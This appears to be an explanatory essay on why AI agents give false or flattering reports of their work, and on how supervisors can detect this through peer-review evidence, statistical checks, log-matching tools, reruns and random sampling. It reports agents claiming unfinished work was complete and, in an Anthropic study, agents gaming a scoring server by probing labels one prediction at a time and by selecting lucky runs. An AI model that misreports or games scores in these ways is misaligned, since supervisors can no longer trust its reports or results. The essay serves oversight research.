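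This is one person's experience, and he points out that his tasks are unusually long, difficult and hard to check. He often couldn't tell a bad tendency from a lack of ability. There are at least three other explanations.

Habit can also produce false reports. In most of the examples an agent learns from, the tests did pass when the worker wrote "all tests pass." The agent may learn to end jobs with that sentence and use it even when it isn't true, though no grader ever rewarded a false claim. Another cause is plain error, as with the agent that mistook sixteen blank answers for a user's decisions. A third is limited ability, since an agent that loses track of a long job, or can't tell good work from bad, will overstate its results even with no incentive to.

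These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | If the agent learns that no one will check | If the supervisor asks directly whether the work is complete | Direction of the mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It seeks apparent success | More false claims | It often admits the gap | Mostly flattering |
| Habit | Little change | It often admits the gap | Mostly flattering |
| Plain error | Little change | It often repeats the mistake | Both ways |
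| Limited ability | Little change | It often can't tell | Both ways |

Greenblatt reports that agents typically said no immediately when asked whether they had completed the full instructions. That counts against error and inability as explanations, but it fits habit just as well as it fits his own account. It also doesn't show that the agent knew the work was incomplete when it wrote the report, because the question may have prompted it to check again. Stronger evidence would be agents avoiding checks that might reveal problems. Greenblatt has the impression, with less confidence, that they are reluctant to run tests of the whole system that might expose a flaw. Habit alone wouldn't produce that reluctance, although he allows that poor engineering judgement might.

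The best test would be to train copies of one model on the same tasks, grading some on the report alone and others on both the report and the record. If the copies graded on the report alone made more false claims on new tasks, the grading would be the cause. Wen and colleagues did something close to this when they rewarded true correctness, although their models were small and the flaws in the set-up make the comparison harder to interpret. To test whether limited ability explains the false claims, researchers could give the same tasks to successively more capable models. OverclaimBench found no effect of capability within the Claude and GPT families, which is some evidence against that explanation.

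The same report can have more than one explanation. For example, an agent might misread a log by accident, and training might be why it doesn't recheck a result that looks good.

Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would virtually disappear. These estimates were for tasks as demanding for future models as his tasks were for the models he used. He thought the problem was very likely to persist on fuzzy tasks, which have no clear test of success and on which experts may disagree.

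### Training on tasks that cannot be done

OpenAI's first remedy is to choose tasks whose outcome it knows in advance, which raises the detection rate to nearly 100%. While training GPT-5, it set the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting this. Some were coding jobs that were far too large or needed a network connection the model didn't have. In the others, OpenAI switched off a tool, made a tool return errors, or removed something essential from the request, such as the image the user was asking about. The grader doesn't need to inspect the work closely, because any claim to have read a missing image must be false.

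OpenAI then compared the reasoning version of GPT-5 with its predecessor, o3:

| Test | Deceptive responses from o3 | Deceptive responses from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Web browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

These are large improvements, and in the coding test they appeared for 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle. But the two models differ in many ways besides this training, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from it. Even if the training worked, that wouldn't prove that reward caused the problem, since rewarding admissions would also help to correct a habit with a different cause.

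All three tests also resemble the training tasks. On a fourth, AbstentionBench, which covers a wider range of questions that have no proper answer, the share that the model correctly declined to answer rose only from 44% to 53%. OpenAI says that its mitigations are imperfect and that the problem needs more research. Consistent with this, Guo and colleagues found misreporting in GPT-5, and Smyth and colleagues did so in its successors.

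The gap may come from what the agent learned to recognise. An impossible task made for training usually has an obvious sign, such as an error code or a missing file. An unfairly tuned baseline or a review that became careless after the fortieth file has no sign that clear. An agent could learn to report broken tools faithfully and still describe the flawed comparison or review as complete. Developers can't solve this just by adding more impossible tasks, because an agent that sees too many of them may learn to give up on difficult ones.

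### Paying for a confession separately

In December 2025, OpenAI described a second remedy, which it tried on a version of GPT-5. After the model answers the user as usual, a separate message asks it for a confession, which is a second report about that answer. The confession lists the explicit and implicit goals the answer should have met, analyses whether it met each one, and reports any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest*. A separate reward model scores the confession alone.

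According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*, a model that cheats in its answer can still earn a reward by truthfully admitting it. In the earlier example, an agent that admitted failure received 0.3 and gave up the chance of earning 1. Here, confessing doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. Suppose an accepted confession earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0. Hiding a fault then earns 1 minus the chance of detection, while admitting it earns 1, so honesty earns more if the judge has any chance of catching the omission. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of true admissions, it needs to catch more than 5% of omissions, compared with 70% under the single reward.

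OpenAI tested the method in 12 evaluations. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes them as covering instruction following, resistance to attempts to bypass safety rules, factual accuracy, and an impossible coding task that called for a script with a running time of almost zero.

Keeping the reward for the confession separate from the reward for the original answer leaves the incentives for the answer unchanged. If a grader rewards convincing reports, the Friday report can be as flattering as before, and a supervisor who doesn't read the confession is no better off. The rewards also have to stay separate, because if the developer starts using confessions to mark down the answers, the agent is again penalized for admitting a fault.

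Rewards for honest confessions still depend on what the judge can see. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes a reward model that scored each confession after receiving the question, the answer and the confession. With these, a judge could detect that an answer had ignored an instruction about length. If the answer were a research report, the judge could not determine how long the agent had spent tuning the baseline unless the report or the confession mentioned it. Omitting a fault the judge cannot detect earns as much reward as admitting it, and earns more if the judge rates a confession that reports no faults as slightly more believable.

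Confession also can't reveal what the agent never found out. If agents avoid tests that might expose a flaw, as Greenblatt suspects, they will have less to confess. The section on uncertainties could help, but only if the judge notices when the agent should have listed a test it didn't run.

### Whether honesty carries over to questions that nobody can check

Both remedies face the objection that a trainer can't reward honesty where nobody knows the truth, which is where a supervisor most needs it. Lang and colleagues proved a version of this too. Even if the trainer knows exactly what the human believes on seeing each log, and corrects for it, the feedback can't reveal any difference in value that never affects what the human prefers. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors, so no amount of feedback on successes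 can show that the user would object to the arrangement. The correction does help in other cases. It led to the best behaviour in three of four small simulations, once by luck, whereas ordinary training never did.

Where trainers can't give feedback, training works only if what the agent learned on the training questions carries over to others. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* (2025) argues that it could. Graders would need only to recognise good ways of looking for an answer, such as changing one's mind in response to evidence and pointing out important uncertainties, even if they didn't know the answer themselves. Trainers would choose questions on which the graders had no strong opinions, so that the agent didn't learn to flatter them. They could then test the agent by withholding everything published after 2020 and seeing whether it rediscovered the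 main findings. The proposal assumes that the agent starts out mostly trying to do its job and stays that way.

Readers of the essay challenged that assumption. One objected that an agent could tell original research from work that humans know how to grade, so its good behaviour on gradable work might not predict its behaviour on original research. Readers also warned that an agent could perform well on average and still lapse occasionally wherever it can get away with it. The author replied that human researchers have similar faults and still make progress, and that the agents need only be as trustworthy as the people they would replace. Neither the essay nor the objections include an experiment.

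OpenAI's results are compatible with both sides. GPT-5 improved on a test unlike its training tasks, as generalisation would produce, but it improved much less there. A more telling test would use questions that seem impossible to check but to which the trainer secretly has the answers, for example because the trainer planted the faults or paid for a slow independent replication. If an agent wrote 100 reports on such questions without a false claim, then probably fewer than 3% of its reports on that kind of question would contain one. That would be good evidence that the agent's honesty doesn't depend on expecting a check. It wouldn't rule out an agent that reports what the trainer believes, since here the trainer believes the truth. To rule that out, the trainer would need questions on which the graders who supplied the training scores would be confidently wrong.

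Another approach is to look for signs of dishonesty inside the model. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on the model trained with RLHF. It did little better than guessing at which programs were bad, although earlier researchers had found that a similar probe separated bad programs from good ones almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. One possible reason is that the earlier model had learned to write flawed code on cue, whereas the RLHF model may have had no internal sign that its programs were wrong. If so, rewarding honesty would not have made it report the faults either.

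## What a careful reader can catch from the report alone

Training can't yet guarantee an honest report, so a supervisor has to read each one critically. The best evidence on what critical reading can achieve comes from peer review, where specialists judge a manuscript for a journal. These reviewers usually don't see the laboratory or the raw data, but they know the field and read a full paper rather than a one-page report.

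### Errors planted in manuscripts

Medical journals have tested their reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many the reviewers reported. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and two colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish. The same year, William Baxt and colleagues sent the reviewers of an emergency-medicine journal an invented trial of a migraine drug. A decade later, Sara Schroter and colleagues reported a study in which they had planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that the study had 607 reviewers, and *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, gives the averages for the three papers.

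| Experiment | Reviewers | Major errors planted | Major errors found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 2 |
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 | About 3.4 |
| Schroter and colleagues | 607 | 9 | 2.6 to 3.0 |

These reviewers missed about two-thirds or more of the errors, even though they could have found every one by reading. In Baxt's experiment, 68% of reviewers didn't notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

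The counts understate how useful reviewers are. Most of Baxt's reviewers recommended rejecting the paper, although even those who did had found only about 39% of the major errors. One serious error is enough to reject a paper, and a reviewer who has found one may not bother to list the rest. One serious error is also enough for a supervisor who only has to decide whether to trust a result. But a supervisor who sends the agent back to correct the work needs a longer list, because the agent may fix only the faults the supervisor names.

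Training reviewers helped little. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on the quality of their reports, though results varied widely between trials. In the *BMJ*'s own trial, newly trained reviewers found about three of nine major errors and untrained reviewers found about two, but the difference had disappeared six months later. Both groups spent nearly two hours on each paper, which is twice as long as the supervisor has on a Friday.

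Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, compared the backgrounds of 306 experienced reviewers with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews. Neither academic rank nor formal training in statistics or critical appraisal predicted better reviews.

A second reader helps. If each reader has an independent 30% chance of spotting any given error, two readers together have a 51% chance. The real gain is probably smaller, because an error that is hard for one specialist to see tends to be hard for another.

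### Jan Hendrik Schön at Bell Labs

The errors in these experiments were all visible on the page. When someone invents data, the page may look perfect.

Jan Hendrik Schön was a physicist at Bell Labs, Lucent's research arm. At his peak he published a paper every eight days on average, and his claims included new superconductors and a transistor made from a single molecule. In May 2002 Bell Labs asked five scientists to investigate him. Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002), in *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*, examined 24 allegations about 25 papers Schön had written with 20 co-authors.

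Schön's co-authors saw drafts and finished graphs. Some had supplied the starting materials, but he did nearly all the rest alone, including building the devices, measuring them and processing the data. No colleague witnessed any of the most significant results. He kept no systematic laboratory records and had deleted almost all the raw data, reportedly because his computer was short of memory. No working devices were left, because some had been damaged during measurement or transport and the others had been thrown away. A co-author who asked to watch one measurement, or to see the raw file behind one graph, would probably have discovered how little evidence there was.

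Managers knew of some problems with Schön's work in autumn 2001 but put them down to sloppiness and poor record-keeping, according to Physics Today's *Investigation finds that one Lucent physicist engaged in scientific misconduct*. That explanation was plausible, because honest researchers do mix up files. Schön gave the same explanation the following spring. Salon (2002) reports that he called the duplicated figures a clerical error and offered replacements.

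Other laboratories had been trying and failing to repeat Jan Hendrik Schön's experiments at Bell Labs. Those failures alone did not expose him, because people could blame them on the skill of whoever attempted the replication. The decisive evidence came when physicists outside Bell Labs noticed the same curves, with identical noise, in different papers. Noise is the random variation in a measurement, and it should differ every time, even when one person measures the same device twice.

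The committee could go further than those readers because some electronic drafts still contained the processed numbers behind the graphs. It found the same whole data sets, single curves and parts of curves presented as results for different materials, as well as mathematical functions that Schön had plotted as if they were measurements. One figure about a superconducting plastic contained identical curves several times, and he couldn't explain how they had got there. Beasley and colleagues concluded that he had committed misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases. They found six others troubling but did not have compelling evidence of misconduct, and the remaining two had no clear connection to a publication. Because the raw data were gone, they could not directly confirm or refute the physics.

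*Science* retracted eight of his papers, according to EBSCO, and the *Physical Review* journals retracted six. Reviewers had approved all of them. Some of the evidence had been in print for months, but a reader had to compare two papers to see it. A supervisor who throws away last month's weekly reports can't compare them with new ones in the same way.

The committee cleared every co-author of misconduct but found it much harder to judge whether they had taken enough responsibility for the papers, because physics had no accepted standard. It rejected the idea that each author is responsible for the whole of a joint paper, and concluded that the co-authors had mostly met their responsibilities. In one case it left open questions that it said it was not qualified to settle. W. F. Brinkman, who had run research at Bell Labs until 2001, agreed that holding all authors jointly responsible was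 unworkable, since one of them might only have grown the crystals. A supervisor can't claim such a limited role, because the supervisor uses the result to decide what happens next.

### Checks that need only the text

A reader can sometimes prove from the report alone that a number is wrong. Suppose the agent reports that the new method answered 84.3% of a 150-question test correctly. No whole number of correct answers gives that score, since 126 would give 84.0% and 127 would give 84.7%.

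Nick Brown and James Heathers devised this check for averages of whole numbers and named it GRIM, for granularity-related inconsistency of means. When they applied it to 71 psychology papers, about half contained at least one impossible average. The agent may have made up an impossible average, but it may also have mistyped the number or dropped some questions without saying so, which the supervisor would also want to know.

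GRIM works only on small samples. A 150-question test can produce only 151 of the 1,001 one-decimal percentages from 0.0 to 100.0, so if an agent picked one at random, GRIM would catch it about 85% of the time. With 1,000 questions or more, all of those percentages are possible and GRIM catches nothing. The same happens if the agent averages ten runs of the 150-question test, because the average covers 1,500 answers.

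A reader can also recompute p-values. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the reported one if the two methods were equally good. Suppose the agent ran each method ten times and reports "t = 1.70, p = 0.03", where t is the gap between the averages divided by its standard error. With that many runs, a t of 1.70 gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the evidence is much weaker than the agent claims.

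A program called statcheck does this automatically for results in the standard format of psychology journals. As mentioned earlier, it found inconsistent results in around half of psychology papers. In about one paper in eight, the error was large enough to change whether a result counted as statistically significant. Agents rarely write in that format, but a supervisor can redo the calculation in a minute.

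Duplicated figures are the third thing to look for. If two training curves in a report rise and dip at the same points, the agent may have plotted one run twice. Two separate runs can also produce identical curves if they use the same settings and the same random starting point. The supervisor should still ask about matching curves, because two such runs count as one piece of evidence.

All three checks can detect numbers or pictures that conflict with each other or with arithmetic, so they miss the many faults in agents' reports that create no such conflict.

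| What the agent did | What the page might reveal |
|---|---|
| Invented an accuracy figure | An impossible value, if the test was small |
| Gave the baseline's score as the new method's | Nothing, unless the same number appears twice |
| Reported the best of 20 runs as typical | Nothing, because the score is real |
| Left out six runs that went wrong | A shortfall, if the reader remembers that the plan was for 20 |
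| Claimed to have read 240 files after opening one | Nothing |
| Tuned the baseline for two hours and the new method for forty | Nothing, unless the agent mentions it |

An agent can also invent results that pass the GRIM test by making up the number of correct answers and calculating the percentage from that number.

Ordinary phrases can leave out as much as numbers do. Passi and Singh (2026), who studied a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents, point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that "cleaned the data" or "removed outliers" can conceal decisions about which measurements to count as errors. They argue that reviewing outputs is therefore not enough in science. A reader who sees such phrases can at least ask how many outliers there were and who decided what counted as one.

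### People reading agents' accounts of their work

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how well people find mistakes in the work of an AI agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants could read the trace, a step-by-step display of the agent's actions with explanations and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many looked closely only if the final answer seemed odd.

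The second study tested three shorter formats. Participants saw a finished task, the agent's answer and one kind of summary, with the full trace still available beside it.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Short written account linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
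| Checklist of requirements, with the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The gap between the flowchart and the checklist is about six judgements out of 23, and each format had its own tasks, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study. The reasons people gave are more informative than the ranking. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process, but a botched comparison can follow the same sensible steps as a sound one.

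In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the trace alone with a display that linked the checklist to the trace. With the linked display, participants caught errors faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271, but did not catch more of them. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. They were more confident in those mistaken judgements when they used the linked display, rating their confidence 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale.

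The green ticks on the checklists probably misled participants. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand from the agent's trace and ticked every requirement the agent claimed to have met, even when it hadn't. Participants could search the web and redo the task themselves, so readers with only a summary would probably do worse.

People also often miss faults when they can inspect the agent's work itself. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote short programs with a coding agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read, run and edit the code. They fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks. In the other 43 they handed over faulty code, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of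 5.

Confidence was therefore a poor warning sign, but more skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time may have gone on the repair, so taking longer might not have helped the others.

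Vigilance may also fade quickly. Each participant had some tasks in which the checks openly failed. When a hidden fault came right after one of these, they fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks, but when one task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. The second figure comes from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues' result needs replicating. If it is confirmed, a supervisor who has just caught an error will read the next report carefully but may relax after one good week.

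None of these tasks lasted long enough to resemble a week of research. The same is true of the tasks in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which studied 17 developers, 12 of them from one company. The developers mostly gave their agents small jobs that were easy to review afterwards. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), 31 people tried two commercial agents on deliberately simple tasks. One recurring problem was that the agents acted as if users already trusted them, without first showing that they deserved it.

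### When the explanation comes with the work

A reader might miss problems partly because the agent's explanation shapes what they look for. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) make this argument about coding agents inside AI companies in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. The team, which includes researchers at Oxford and the nonprofit SaferAI, used a safety-engineering method that examines how a system can go wrong even when no single part has failed.

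In the company that Carlucci and colleagues model, the human reviewer receives the agent's code and its explanation together. The reviewer reads the explanation before the code or alongside it, and so expects the code to do what the agent intended. The reviewer then checks whether the code matches the explanation instead of asking what the code does and whether that is right. Carlucci and colleagues call this "rationale-anchored review". They stress that "a careful reviewer is still anchored", so the problem doesn't come from haste.

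If they are right, giving a supervisor more time, access and skill would solve only part of the problem. In the Friday report, an agent might explain that the new method beats the baseline because it handles noisy data better. The supervisor then looks for signs of that in the results, finds some, and never asks how long the agent spent tuning the baseline.

So far this is only an argument. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, used a language model to suggest candidate patterns, and say they haven't confirmed that the effect occurs in practice. The study in which people accepted wrong answers because the process seemed reasonable is consistent with the argument, but it didn't isolate the effect of the explanation. Researchers could isolate it by giving two groups of reviewers the same flawed work, including the agent's explanation for only one group, and counting the faults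 each group finds.

Removing the explanation altogether would also cause problems, since participants in the checklist condition often found it hard to follow what the agent had done and went back to the full trace more than with the other formats. Before opening the report, a supervisor could instead list what a fair comparison requires, such as equal tuning, ten runs of each method and all three datasets, then look for each item before reading the agent's explanation of why the method works. If the report doesn't mention tuning, the supervisor knows to ask about it.

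## Checking a report against records, repeated runs and samples

Many faults in an agent's report can't be detected by reading it. To find them, a supervisor can compare the report with the record of the work, run the experiment again or, when there isn't time to check everything, pick a few claims at random and check those thoroughly.

### Matching claims to the log

Many research teams use experiment trackers, programs that save the settings and results of every run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, points out that a tracker can confirm that a run is repeatable, but not that the agent described it correctly. Somebody has to compare the agent's description with the record to find any differences, and the tracker doesn't require anyone to do so.

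Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in more than a third of the coding reports they sampled. They built FaithDetector, a tool that checks a finished report against the conversation and tool records that came before it. It uses GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to pick out the claims that the records could confirm or contradict and compare each one with the relevant part of the records. It then labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, quotes the evidence and gives a reason.

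In one case, an agent reported building a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down. Its saved code used a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector found the button and marked the claim as unfaithful.

Yang and colleagues compared FaithDetector with a plain request to the same model: "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The model saw the same reports and records both times, but only FaithDetector's instructions drew on the kinds of false claim the researchers had found earlier. Human annotators had already decided whether each of 2,356 claims was faithful.

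The results depend on two measures. Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are right, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that it catches. A score called F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Yang and colleagues calculated F1 once for spotting unfaithful claims and once for recognising faithful ones. The average of the two is the macro-F1.

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
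|---|---|---|
| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| F1 on unfaithful claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
| F1 on faithful claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Averaging the two scores matters because roughly four in five of the claims were faithful. A detector that called every claim faithful would be right about 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about 44%.

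Judging from the percentages, the annotators had found about 480 unfaithful claims. FaithDetector missed about 60 of them and wrongly flagged about 40 faithful claims. The plain request missed nearly 200 and wrongly flagged nearly 80. A supervisor using FaithDetector would get about one alarm per report, each with a quotation to look at, which is manageable in an hour.

Some of the false alarms are debatable. In one case, an agent reported that an installation command had created a file, as that command normally does. The annotators accepted the claim because the command had succeeded, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. The same team wrote the categories, labelled the claims and built the detector, and acknowledges that the labels may share some of the detector's mistakes.

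A larger weakness is that FaithDetector checks only what the report claims. If an agent leaves out six failed runs, the detector may have no sentence to check. Yang and colleagues also warn that using such a detector to train agents might teach them to evade it.

### Tracing a number to its run

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that uses no AI model and always gives the same verdict on the same files. It checks only numbers, and tries to trace each reported number to the run that produced it.

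Suppose a paper says that a new method reached 85.9% accuracy. The checker collects the words around that number. It searches the agent's result files for values that round to 85.9%, and collects the words that label each one, such as a column heading and a file name. It then scores each match by how well the two sets of words overlap:

score = shared words ÷ √(different words in the two sets combined × words around the number)

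A match needs a score of at least 0.12. With 15 words around the number and three in the label, two shared words score 0.13 and one scores 0.06.

The checker then repeats the search with ten decoys, which are wrong values close to the reported one. For 85.9%, the decoys would be the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 points above and below it. The checker certifies the reported number only if it scores better than every decoy, because otherwise the match could easily be a coincidence.

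In one paper, an agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. A result file contained 0.87487 under a label that included the words "entropy" and "bits", and no decoy matched as well, so the checker certified the number. Another reported result, 0.1000, appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, and the checker did not certify it. Human annotators agreed with the checker in both cases.

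The checker certified 85 of the 211 reported results that the annotators had labelled, and 78 of those 85 were traceable to the right source. It certified only 1.3% of the numbers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, most of which appeared somewhere in the files. A certificate is therefore good evidence, though not proof. Two shared words can be enough for the checker to match a number to the wrong source, as with the label "baseline test accuracy" and a sentence about the new method's test accuracy.

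A supervisor can infer much less from a missing certificate than from a certificate. The researchers estimate that the checker certifies only 23% of the results in these papers, a smaller share than in the labelled sample, which deliberately included extra certified numbers. Of the 126 results in the sample that it didn't certify, 80 were also traceable, so a supervisor who treated uncertified numbers as false would be wrong more often than right. The checker missed some traceable results because the sentence contained so many numbers and words that it overlapped little with any one label, and others because an unrelated log line matched better than the true source.

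Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave the job to an AI verifier, Claude Opus 5.5. The verifier received the same labelling guide, passage from the paper and three best matches from the files as the annotators.

| | Traceable numbers accepted, out of 158 | Other numbers accepted, out of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Number checker | 49% | 13% |
| AI verifier | 95% | 36% |

The AI verifier accepted nearly all the good numbers, but it also accepted 19 bad ones, all of them real values from the wrong source. Supervisors most need help with this mistake, because a misattributed number also looks right to someone reading quickly. The checker and the AI verifier work better together. Of the 129 results that the researchers had not used to tune any method, 52 passed both, and 51 of those were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using the AI verifier to sort the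 rest for a human. The verifier still needs another tool to find candidate matches, and in this test the checker did that.

Both methods depend on orderly files. The checker finished on 102 of the 135 papers in the collection, and nearly all the others had result files too large for the researchers' time or storage limits.

A supervisor who would rather trace a claim by hand could use the tool described in *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026). It runs alongside an agent, copies the agent's session and links each conclusion to the actions, files and tests behind it. The supervisor could start from "the new method wins by two points", go back to the table of results and then to the command that produced the table, and see whether anything had tested that command. The copied records don't depend on the agent's account. But a second AI system draws the links, so a missing link may be that system's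 mistake. The reader can open the original records to check.

All these tools rely on a record of what the agent did. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report for the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that help people catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening.

A report can match a complete record perfectly and still present a flawed result, because the match shows only that the report describes the work accurately. It won't reveal copied test examples or an undertuned baseline. A supervisor who spends all the available time matching claims to the log may therefore feel sure of the result without having tested it.

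### Running the experiment again

The supervisor can check whether a result is sound by trying to reproduce it. How much this reveals depends on what changes between the two attempts.

| What the supervisor runs | What it can expose | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's program with the same settings and random starting points | Numbers that the program never produced | A lucky run, copied test examples, an undertuned baseline |
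| The same program with new random starting points | A lucky run | Copied test examples, an undertuned baseline |
| The trained models on data the agent has never seen | Copied test examples | An undertuned baseline |
| A new comparison, with the baseline tuned from scratch | An undertuned baseline | A badly chosen question |

Repeating an experiment from new random starting points is often a useful check for the computing time it takes. In the earlier example, the agent ran a worthless method 20 times and reported its best score, 85.9%, when the true average was 84%. Five new runs would average about 84%, with a standard error of 0.45 points, so the reported score would be more than four standard errors too high. Those five runs would take a quarter of the computing time of the original 20. This is easy if a run takes ten minutes, but may be infeasible if a run takes a week on hundreds of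 processors.

Software can do some of the preparation. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes a system that lists the dataset, settings and reported result for each claim in a paper, finds the code that should have produced the result, and runs that code when reading alone can't settle the claim.

When a repeated run doesn't reproduce a reported result, the supervisor still has to work out why. The agent may have misreported the result, or the second run may have used a different version of some program. A successful repeat supports only the result it reproduced.

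### Nine agents and a score they could not write themselves

A supervisor can also withhold the correct answers to a test, have the agent submit its predictions, and calculate the score, so the agent has no opportunity to misreport it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues did this at Anthropic in 2026 with nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*).

The agents worked on an open problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers study this by having a weak model teach a strong one. The weak teacher labels the training examples and gets some of them wrong. The agents had to find a way of training the strong student so that it did as well as if the labels had been correct. Wen and colleagues scored each attempt by the "performance gap recovered":

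PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher scored 60% and a student trained on correct labels scored 80%, a method that got the student to 75% would have a PGR of 0.75.

In the main task, the models had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. The researchers removed the correct labels from the agents' workspaces. An agent could send its predictions to a separate server any number of times, and the server returned a score each time.

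Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. The comparison is a little unfair to the humans, because they were adapting other people's methods while the agents could invent their own. The difference is still large, and the supervisor can check it without relying on the agents' report.

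But the agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some tried many random starting points, kept the model that scored best, used it to train the next one, and repeated the process. Some worked out correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score rose. In two further tasks from Wen and colleagues, models judged whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, so they didn't need the teacher or the student.

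None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low, around ten for hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

In each of these cases, the server calculated the score correctly from the predictions it received, so a supervisor who recomputed it would get the same number. But the supervisor wanted to know whether the method would work elsewhere, and the test became a poor guide to that because the agents could consult it repeatedly.

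Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and coding, tasks they had held back. Both ideas came from the chatbot task, the only one they had used to develop methods, partly because it was harder to game. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the method. The best idea worked on both mathematics and coding. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, apparently because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker there.

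They also tried one of the leading ideas on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with the company's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspect they hadn't found the right way to draw out what the larger model knew. If so, the idea may still work, but a supervisor could not have judged whether to adopt it from its high score on the small models.

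This suggests that a supervisor should keep back a second test that the agent can't query, and use it only once or twice. The test should also come from a different source. On the mathematics and coding tasks, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on test problems that were meant to be different, because those problems contained the same patterns.

Such tests take skill and time to build, and a single score leaves out much of what matters. Wen and colleagues mention, for example, whether a method uses hardware efficiently and whether it fits existing systems. A company might reject a method with a PGR of 0.97 if it falls short on either.

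### Choosing claims at random

A supervisor who has only an hour can't trace or repeat everything, but can check a few claims thoroughly. Suppose the report makes N claims, D of them are false, and the supervisor checks n chosen at random. The chance of catching at least one false claim is

1 − C(N − D, n) ÷ C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n claims from N. The fraction is the chance that all n chosen claims are true.

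If two of the 50 claims in a report are false, a supervisor who checks five at random has a 19% chance of finding at least one of the false ones. Raising that chance to 90% takes 34 checks. At ten minutes per check, five fit into an hour, but 34 take more than five and a half hours.

| False claims among 50 | 5 checks | 10 checks | 20 checks | 34 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 40% | 68% |
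| 2 | 19% | 36% | 64% | 90% |
| 5 | 42% | 69% | 93% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 69% | 92% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |

Checking a small sample of claims will usually expose a report that is false throughout, but it can easily miss a single important lie. Five clean checks are weak evidence that a report is accurate. If 21 of a report's 50 claims were false, five claims chosen at random would still all be true about one time in 18.

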